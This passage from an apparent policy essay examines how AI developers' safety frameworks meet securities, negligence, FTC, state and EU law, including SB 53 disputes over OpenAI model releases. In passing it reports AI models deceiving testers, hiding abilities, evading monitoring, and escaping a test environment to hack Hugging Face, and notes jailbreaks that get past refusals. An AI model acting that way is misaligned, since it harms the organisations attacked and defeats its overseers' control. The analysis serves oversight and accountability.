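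This outcome settles little about the law. Engelmayer never ruled on whether the Security Statement was misleading. In its notice of the dismissal, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described the decision as an exercise of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The case also had unusual weaknesses. As Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out, Brown had not drafted the Security Statement, and SolarWinds had published it nearly a year before first selling shares to the public. A future SEC could bring a stronger case. Shareholders can also sue without the SEC, and in 2022 SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a class action about its security claims.

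Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic was pitching investors in October 2026 on one of the largest public share offerings in history. Once a company's shares are publicly traded, a disappointed shareholder can search its old safety policies for claims that weren't true. Federal law partly protects companies from private suits over predictions and plans that carry proper warnings, but not over statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

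### Carelessness and a company's own rules

A person who sues for negligence over a physical injury has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Reasonable care means what a sensible person would have done in the circumstances, whatever the defendant wrote in its manual. Courts have had to decide how a jury may use the manual as evidence.

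The leading modern case is *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright*, which the Indiana Supreme Court decided in 2002. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the garden section of a Wal-Mart store. The jury saw the company's handbook, which contained detailed procedures for spills. The trial judge told jurors that violations of the handbook tended to show the degree of care Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary care. The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000 and reduced them to $420,000 because she was partly at fault.

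The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. Jurors could consider the handbook as evidence, but they had to judge Wal-Mart by what a reasonable store would do, not by what Wal-Mart thought was reasonable. The court pointed out that a store might mop up more often than safety requires, for example because it wants to look clean. It also wanted companies to be able to follow best practices without those practices becoming legal minimums.

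Judges have worried about this for more than a century. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let a jury consider a streetcar company's rules. It reasoned that if such rules were admitted, a company that wrote them more carefully would be worse off in court, and would do better to have none. Massachusetts' highest court allowed the evidence in *Stevens v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1904), reasoning that a company knows its own business and that its safety rules help to show what it thought was dangerous.

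Most courts now follow something like the Indiana approach. So does the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, a departure from one's own standard can be evidence of negligence, but the standard doesn't raise the level of care the law requires. New York's highest court has gone further in protecting ambitious rules, holding that breach of an internal rule can't count as evidence of negligence if the rule requires more than reasonable care.

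HR Insider's warning that a court may judge employers by their own written procedure is therefore too strong for most American courts. But a broken rule can be very damaging evidence because it shows that the company had thought about the danger and considered the precaution practical, which are often the hardest things for an injured person to prove. Whatever the judge's instructions, a juror may also find "they broke their own rule" easier to follow than expert testimony about what a reasonable company would have done.

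Suppose an AI developer promises to test every model for dangerous medical advice but skips the test for one model, and that model's advice injures a patient. Skipping the test doesn't by itself make the developer liable. The patient would have to show that a reasonable developer would have run the test and that it would probably have caught the problem. The developer's policy would help with the first point but hardly at all with the second. The patient's case would be stronger if most other developers ran the same test, because courts also treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. An ambitious commitment therefore carries more legal weight as more companies adopt it.

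### Tasks that other people rely on

Someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task can acquire a legal duty to do it carefully once other people rely on it. The US Supreme Court explained this duty in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard ran a lighthouse on Chandeleur Island, off Louisiana. The light went out, a barge under tow ran aground, and seawater ruined its cargo. The Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run the lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep it working, and to repair it or warn people if it failed.

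Under the Restatement's version of this rule, a person who takes on a task to protect someone else can be liable for doing it carelessly if the failure makes the danger greater than if they had never taken it on, or if the injured person relied on the task being done. This test is close to comparing an unmet commitment with no commitment at all. In the earlier gas-alarm example, the workers who left their detectors in their lockers because of the notice would have a good argument. The Falconbridge miner would have a weaker one, unless he could show that he would have carried a radio if he hadn't expected someone to check on him.

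For AI companies, this rule suits everyday safety features better than promises about catastrophic risks. A parent might stop checking a child's chats because a company promises to send an alert if the child seems to be in danger. If the company carelessly fails to send it, the parent can say they would otherwise have kept checking. Hardly anyone outside the field reads safety frameworks, so few members of the public could say they relied on one. Governments and business customers do read them, but someone injured in an attack would still have to show that this reliance led to their injury.

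### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

At the end of September 2026, the FTC disclosed that it had been investigating possible dangers from AI since that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, links the demands to several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests.

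Each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An agency would collect roughly this material to compare a company's public claims with its practices, although the FTC has not confirmed that this is its purpose. Curi reports that on October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has told potential investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

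None of this means either company has broken the law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson told CBS News the matter was about potential violations. The FTC had not announced any finding when it demanded the testimony. The agency can also pursue unfair practices, which don't require a misleading statement, so a company with no published safety policy could still face that kind of case if its models hacked someone's website.

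If the FTC brings a deception case about a safety framework, the outcome may depend largely on whether the framework's promises were material. A business choosing where to put confidential data might well care how an AI company protects its systems. It is less clear that someone choosing a chatbot to plan meals cares whether the developer tested whether it could help make bioweapons. The FTC could rely on its presumption that explicit claims are material, but the company could try to rebut that by pointing out that most customers never saw the framework.

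### Lawsuits that quote AI companies' policies

State governments have gone further than the FTC. *Complaint* (2026), filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office on June 1, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of violating Florida's consumer protection law. Most of the complaint concerns harm to users, including suicides and violent crimes after conversations with ChatGPT, but Florida also uses several of OpenAI's safety statements against it.

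The most general statement Florida cites is the claim on OpenAI's website that safety is "core to our mission". Florida presents it as part of a marketing campaign that made ChatGPT seem safe. Under the reasoning in SolarWinds, a judge could easily dismiss this statement, taken alone, as puffery.

Florida also cites the superalignment pledge, and alleges that OpenAI devoted only 1% to 2% of its computing power to the work instead of 20%. It quotes a New Yorker article in which a researcher on the team recalled that most of this computing power was on the oldest machines "with the worst chips". If true, these details would make the shortfall much larger than bookkeeping differences could explain. But Florida leaves out that the pledge ran for four years and covered only computing power secured by July 2023.

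The third example is OpenAI's safety framework. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and cut months of testing to one week. It contrasts this with the framework, which it says required highly qualified experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively. The state doesn't explain in that passage why GPT-4o counted as high-risk, and OpenAI's evaluation later rated it a medium risk. So OpenAI may have rushed its testing without breaching the requirement Florida cites.

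It isn't clear how much these policies will affect the outcome. In the first count of its complaint, Florida lists releasing a product without adequate testing as one of OpenAI's unfair practices, but it does not list breaking the computing pledge. The state mainly uses the pledge and the framework to argue that OpenAI understood the dangers and put profit first, much as Wal-Mart's handbook was used as evidence of carelessness.

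In October 2026 at least eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states may find "adequate" hard to prove or disprove because the word is vague, and vagueness also makes it hard to count how often companies keep their commitments.

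Private plaintiffs have cited published policies too. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later alleged that OpenAI's published instructions for its models had once required them to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that shortly before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this requirement with an instruction not to change or quit the conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and has pointed to its own written rules, including terms of use that require minors to have a parent's permission.

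The Raine case concerns a company rewriting a rule rather than breaking one. If the parents are right about the change, the old rule helps them argue that OpenAI knew of a safer approach and dropped it. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the change, since a refusal can also harm someone in distress by ending the conversation. But a company that rewrites a safety policy in time to avoid a breach may still have to explain the change to a jury.

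### Does legal exposure make the public less safe?

Legal exposure increases risk to the public only if companies respond to it by protecting people less. They might do this by replacing precise commitments with vague ones. After the SolarWinds ruling, a lawyer would have good reason to prefer "we place a premium on security" to a sentence about password rules. That would leave overseers with less to check and staff with less to follow.

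A company might also stop writing down its own failures. Brown's presentations about security weaknesses were useful warnings inside SolarWinds, but the SEC used them as evidence that he knew the Security Statement was wrong. The SEC would have had a harder time suing him if he had never looked for the weaknesses, or had mentioned them only in conversation. Tannenbaum and Rudawski note that many companies and security chiefs feared the case would discourage security teams from looking for gaps. AI developers could react the same way, because a cautious lawyer would now advise against a document like the list of its own shortfalls that Anthropic published in 2024.

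The law of deception punishes the mismatch between what a company claims and what it does, not ambition itself. The company can fix the mismatch by doing what it claims or by correcting the claim. Correcting the claim can also make people safer. If the factory in the gas example took down its notice about daily checks, the workers would start carrying their detectors again. Candour also seems fairly safe in court, since the judge in SolarWinds dismissed the legal claim about the company's warning that it couldn't prevent every attack.

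I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but some ways of correcting a false statement take much less work than others. SolarWinds might have needed months to review every employee's access rights, whereas someone could have edited the Security Statement in an afternoon. A company can also replace a false claim with a vague assurance, which is as easy to write as an honest admission and sounds much better. Judges excuse such puffery because they assume that reasonable people don't rely on it. If customers do rely on it, the company has removed the liability but still gives them much of the same false assurance.

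Negligence law gives companies less reason to delete their rules. Without its handbook, Wal-Mart would still have been legally required to clean up puddles, and its floors would probably have had more of them. Deleting a useful rule removes one piece of evidence from a future lawsuit but makes an accident more likely.

Some evidence exists about how companies respond, but not enough to tell which response is most common. Lawyers' advice varies. As described earlier, Ogletree Deakins told employers to consider removing ambitious steps that they hadn't implemented and didn't need. Tannenbaum and Rudawski recommend that companies check public statements against verified technical facts. Jenner & Block recommend that too, but also suggest that companies consider showing their security claims only to certain customers. Limiting access in this way would reduce the legal risk without improving anyone's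 security, and would make the claims harder for outsiders to check.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from investigations of data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, and sometimes not to recommend improvements, because opponents in a lawsuit might obtain the documents. Companies therefore learned less from their own breaches. The lawyers were worried about liability in general, not just broken promises, but there is no obvious reason they would worry less about a written finding that a company had ignored its own policy.

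Enforcement can also make companies do what they promised. The hotel group Wyndham claimed on its website to protect guests' data with firewalls and standard industry practices. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the details of more than 600,000 payment cards. The FTC sued, and in a 2015 settlement Wyndham agreed to maintain a security programme for card data, with annual audits, for 20 years. Fortune reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, although that dispute was more about teenage addiction than broken promises. Neither settlement is evidence about the many companies that changed their wording or practices before being sued.

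Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened their pledges to pause before the FTC sent its subpoenas. Competition explains those changes at least as well as fear of lawsuits. The revisions they make now, while the FTC is reading their documents and several states are suing OpenAI, will be better evidence of how legal exposure affects what they are willing to put in writing.

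## Laws that hold AI developers to frameworks they write themselves

Under consumer protection and negligence law, an unfollowed safety policy matters only as evidence that a company misled someone or was careless. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large AI developer breaks the law if it doesn't comply with its own safety framework, even if nobody relied on the framework and nobody was hurt. The developer largely decides how safe its models have to be, because it writes the framework and the state doesn't set a required level of safety.

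### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies in full only to a company that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the company's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make or release a weapon such as a bioweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

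The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. The legislature specified the topics but let each company decide how to address them. One developer can set a low threshold and another a high one, and both comply as long as they follow their own frameworks.

Other duties make it easier to find out whether developers followed their frameworks. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, or punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a violation to the state. That protection could help expose undisclosed lapses like OpenAI's superalignment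 shortfall.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. Since every company with these duties has revenue above $500 million, the penalty for a single violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law has no such requirement.

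SB 53 excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required safeguard may be excused for saying it complied, but not for skipping the safeguard.

A company can also change its framework whenever it likes, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This is looser than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required changes to appear in the document before they took effect. SB 53 seems to let a company change a rule, release a model under the new rule, and explain the change up to a month later. Still, a material change like Anthropic's quiet removal of its ASL-4 promise would now need a public justification.

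### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is mostly a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties on developers directly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show they are meeting those duties.

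| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10²⁶ calculations | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ calculations; the Code applies only to companies that sign it |
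| What the framework must contain | A description of the company's approach to ten topics | A description "in detail" of how it handles the same ten topics | Under the Code, risk levels, the safeguards needed at each level, and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
| What the company must follow | Its own framework | Its own framework | The AI Act's duties; signatories also promise to implement their frameworks |
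| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office that can make rules | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not yet in force | Duties apply; Commission enforcement was scheduled to start on August 2, 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

The most important difference between the two American laws may turn out to be New York's new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office can adopt regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could therefore respond if companies publish frameworks with too little detail to be useful. New York can also seek up to $3 million for each repeat violation. But its legislators also weakened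 their bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final text leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

The EU's Code specifies the contents of a framework in much more detail. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and to estimate when they will reach the next one. They add a safety margin for errors in their tests, and proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. At least once a year, they review their compliance, list every time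 they didn't follow the framework, and explain why. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted.

The Code shows that a public body can specify the form of a framework while letting companies choose where to set the levels and what counts as acceptable.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the AI Act. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its *Code of Practice Explorer*.

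Suppose a developer deletes a promise to test its models for dangerous hacking abilities. California can no longer punish it for skipping the tests, as long as its framework still covers the required topics. In the EU, deleting the promise would reduce its legal exposure much less, because the law would still require it to evaluate its most advanced models and reduce their risks.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

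The first public dispute about SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, described it as the first model the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it had used since before SB 53. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks at scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. The company therefore applied safeguards designed to stop criminals from misusing the model.

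The disagreement is about a second set of safeguards, which protect against the model itself rather than its users. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a High cybersecurity rating also requires protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these protections and so broke SB 53.

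OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a sentence in the system card that was meant to clarify it. According to that sentence, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

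Several outside readers didn't find the framework ambiguous, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and, as Gallagher reports, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. Gallagher also points out that OpenAI acknowledged later in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI's reading may be what its drafters intended, and it makes some sense, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer opportunities to go rogue. But the company treated the two kinds of uncertainty differently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it concluded from indirect evidence that the model lacked it. That conclusion is harder to accept because OpenAI advertised in the system card's opening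 lines that the model could "take on long-running tasks".

The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, which published the clarification in the release documents for the model in dispute. OpenAI had nothing to amend if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant, but if it changed the requirement, OpenAI should arguably have revised the framework itself and published a justification. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

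A court's reading of an unclear framework is hard to predict. Courts often interpret ambiguous contracts against whoever wrote them, which here would be OpenAI, but they also tend to hesitate before penalizing someone for breaking an unclear rule. A developer that benefits from ambiguity in its framework would have a reason to leave it unclear.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The public therefore can't tell whether the state rejected the complaint, is still examining it, or never took it up.

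### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI declares that this document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For most of these risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of increasing danger.

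Four months later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for its major releases since May (a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September). It had instead published ratings under the Preparedness Framework, including a cybersecurity rating of "Critical", the highest available, for Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

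For cybersecurity, OpenAI has a fairly good answer. The new framework defines Tier 2 in almost the same words the old one used for High. Tier 3 covers models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses, or carry out new kinds of attack, with little or no human help, which closely resembles Forlini's description of the Critical rating. Someone who knows that Astra is Critical can therefore probably work out its tier. OpenAI could have printed the tier, but the public didn't lose much information without it.

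Loss of control is a more serious problem for OpenAI because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it. That older framework does cover AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's new framework includes under loss of control. But readers would not learn from the older framework, for example, how well a model can evade monitoring, which OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers partly depend on.

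OpenAI's promise is weaker than the accusation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It described its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, and it has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI could argue that it never promised a tier for every model in every category.

But OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the day of release. If it didn't, it would have to explain why its stated practice didn't apply to a model it considered dangerous enough for its highest cybersecurity rating. This looks like the strongest part of the Midas Project's case, and it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI used the word "tier".

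The missing assessment would also have been useful. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. An overseer who had read the new framework might reasonably have expected the next system card to cover this kind of danger.

No authority appears to have publicly acted on either allegation. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns federal consumer protection law, and a finding under that law wouldn't settle whether OpenAI violated SB 53. If California won the maximum penalty for three violations, OpenAI would owe $3 million, compared with the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives for the company.

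### The reward for writing less

Suppose two developers each release ten models a year, and each skips a loss-of-control test on one of them. The first has written in its framework that it tests every model, while the second has written that it tests models "where appropriate". California can seek up to $1 million from the first but would struggle to get anything from the second, although the public faces the same danger from both. A third developer that tests only five of its ten models could comply fully if its framework accurately described that practice.

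This incentive is stronger than under negligence law, where a company has a duty to take care whether or not it has a handbook. If a developer deletes a sentence from its framework, SB 53 no longer requires it to do what the sentence described. Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies are completely free to choose the rules and are only required to follow them.

Several things limit how little a company can write. Its framework has to cover all ten topics, and a company that publishes almost nothing about one of them might not comply. It has to publicly justify any weakening of the framework. Business customers may prefer a supplier with detailed commitments. The fine is also too small to give companies much reason to write weak commitments to avoid it. Gallagher argues both that the penalty does little to deter OpenAI or Anthropic and that the law encourages companies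 to write weak rules. Both can be true only if companies care about something besides the fine. They probably do, since a court ruling that a company had broken its own safety rules would help the states and families already suing OpenAI.

OpenAI's new framework only partly fits the prediction. It contains many hedges, but it also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control more broadly than the voluntary framework does. OpenAI probably broadened this coverage because the EU's Code lists both among the risks that signatories must address, and SB 53 covers models that evade human control. The minimum requirements seem to have made the company write more. The dispute in September arose partly because OpenAI had written down something it may not have been ready to do for every model.

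### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary commitments before OpenAI did. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document that it intends to be voluntary. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework is much thinner. It defines tiers of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards when a model reaches them. The detailed commitments are in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

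Gallagher concludes that Anthropic treated SB 53 as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", and that other companies will follow. The criticism is serious because Anthropic had endorsed the law as a way to make all developers explain how they manage risk. If Gallagher's description is right, California could enforce the compliance framework perfectly and Anthropic would still be free to ignore its most specific promises. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the framework requires so little.

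The thin description may still satisfy SB 53, which requires the company to describe how it approaches safeguards. New York's requirement, which takes effect in January, is to describe them "in detail", and that could be harder to satisfy with the same document.

There is also a good case for having two documents. A voluntary policy can include goals that a company isn't sure it can reach, and the company might delete them if it could be fined for missing them. The Indiana Supreme Court had a similar concern when it refused to let Wal-Mart's handbook set the legal standard of care. OpenAI gives further reasons for separating its own documents. It wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and sometimes go beyond legal requirements. The framework may also define catastrophic risk differently, and it doesn't depend on a legal threshold for computing power.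 In its announcement, OpenAI describes the legal document as applying parts of the framework's approach to specific regulatory duties.

Keeping an ambitious voluntary policy separate from the legally binding framework protects it from legal pressure, but not from competition. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, about two months after SB 53 began requiring it to publish a binding framework. The promise might not have survived in the binding framework either, because Anthropic could have amended that too. SB 53 would then have required Anthropic to publish a justification, but it publicly explained the change to its voluntary policy without being required to.

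The voluntary policies may also be legally enforceable. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic's voluntary policy said it was running tests that it had stopped, the Attorney General could try to bring a case over the statement. The state might even argue that a voluntary policy is a binding framework, because the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and both companies' voluntary policies seem to fit. The companies would answer that the law requires one framework and that they have named it. The text doesn't settle the question. If a court sided with the state, companies would have a strong reason to cut their voluntary policies back to match the frameworks they have named.

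### Can governments write better rules?

The main defence of SB 53's design is that nobody yet knows what a good detailed rule would be. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Anthropic's history supports his argument. If California had copied the sixfold warning margin from Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, it would have required every large developer to do something Anthropic itself couldn't reliably do.

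Letting developers write their own frameworks also gives regulators different approaches to compare. A law that punishes only broken promises is also easier to pass. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier state bill that would have required safety tests for some models before release.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies shouldn't write them either. In American financial reporting, a nonprofit board of accounting experts writes the standards and the SEC oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them.

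The comparison with accounting is limited, because accountants have had much longer to learn how to measure profits than anyone has had to learn how to measure a model's autonomy. Like OpenAI in February, an expert board would have had no definitive test. But it could have decided in advance what developers must do when a test is inconclusive, for example by requiring them to assume that a model has a dangerous ability until they have good evidence that it doesn't. Choosing that default doesn't require better science, and a developer that wants to release the model is poorly placed to choose it impartially.

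The EU's Code is the best evidence that requiring minimum content is feasible. Independent experts drafted the safety chapter over about nine months, with several rounds of feedback from developers and others. It requires measurable tiers for the main risks and a safety margin, and leaves the choice of tests largely to companies. Public documents can still be unclear. OpenAI's published summary contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, even though the Code requires them for that risk. The unredacted framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

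Rules about content also need someone to check whether companies follow them. An outside reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could have found out fairly quickly whether the company had assessed Astra for loss of control. The Midas Project could only look for the assessment in public documents. Gallagher reports that AVERI, an institute for verifying AI companies' claims, is starting to develop ways to do this kind of check, but warns that auditing won't help much if the standard is hollow. Even when a standard is demanding, if only the company can check compliance, outsiders have to look for evidence in whatever it chooses to publish, as they did with the White House commitments.

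I think a few minimum requirements are easier to justify than detailed technical rules. California could require companies to identify every binding commitment, report the result of each required assessment, and publish any reinterpretation of a commitment before relying on it. The state wouldn't need to know which safety test is best to require these things. These requirements would have made both disputes with OpenAI easier to resolve, though they wouldn't have stopped the company from choosing weaker commitments.

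### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI and other large technology companies had fought the bill that Newsom vetoed, and OpenAI didn't support SB 53 until after he signed it.

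The request followed the July breakout, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 didn't require it to. The law generally treats a loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The Assembly's analysis of the late amendments shows that lawmakers had deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm.

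OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The law would set these duties itself, whereas most of SB 53 lets developers choose their own.

Critics suspected that OpenAI was asking for more regulation out of self-interest. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who argued that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb compliance costs. But most start-ups would be exempt if the new duties applied only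 to companies above the existing $500 million revenue threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

OpenAI could have started monitoring its models without a new law, and a voluntary promise would have been politically easier. But a law would also bind its competitors, which would remove some of the pressure that led companies to weaken their pledges to pause. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. Congress could also override any state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

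OpenAI's two proposals would create duties that the company couldn't remove by editing its own framework. But neither would settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards or whether Astra needed a published loss-of-control assessment.

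## How demanding commitments drive or distort decisions inside a company

In both disputes, OpenAI's own staff judged how dangerous a model was, and their judgement determined which safeguards the company had to apply. A demanding commitment can lead people in that position to build safeguards they would otherwise have postponed, or to decide that a model isn't dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have sped up the safeguards for ASL-3, while its higher levels put staff under pressure to play down what the company's models could do.

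### How a public requirement got classifiers built

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires it, at ASL-3, to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find jailbreaks, wordings that get around the refusal. Anthropic therefore developed classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. Karnofsky, who advised the company on carrying out the RSP, believes its models would be easier to jailbreak on these subjects without something very much like that policy.

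Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into the systems that serve customers and to keep the classifiers fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Anthropic also had to get the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same classifiers. The people doing these jobs had different managers and different opinions about the danger, and many had more urgent things to do.

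Work split across departments can fail without anyone opposing it. Suppose five departments must all close their security gaps, because an attacker needs only one, and each has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all five do is only 33%. If a public deadline raises each department's chance to 95%, the chance that all five finish on time rises to 77%.

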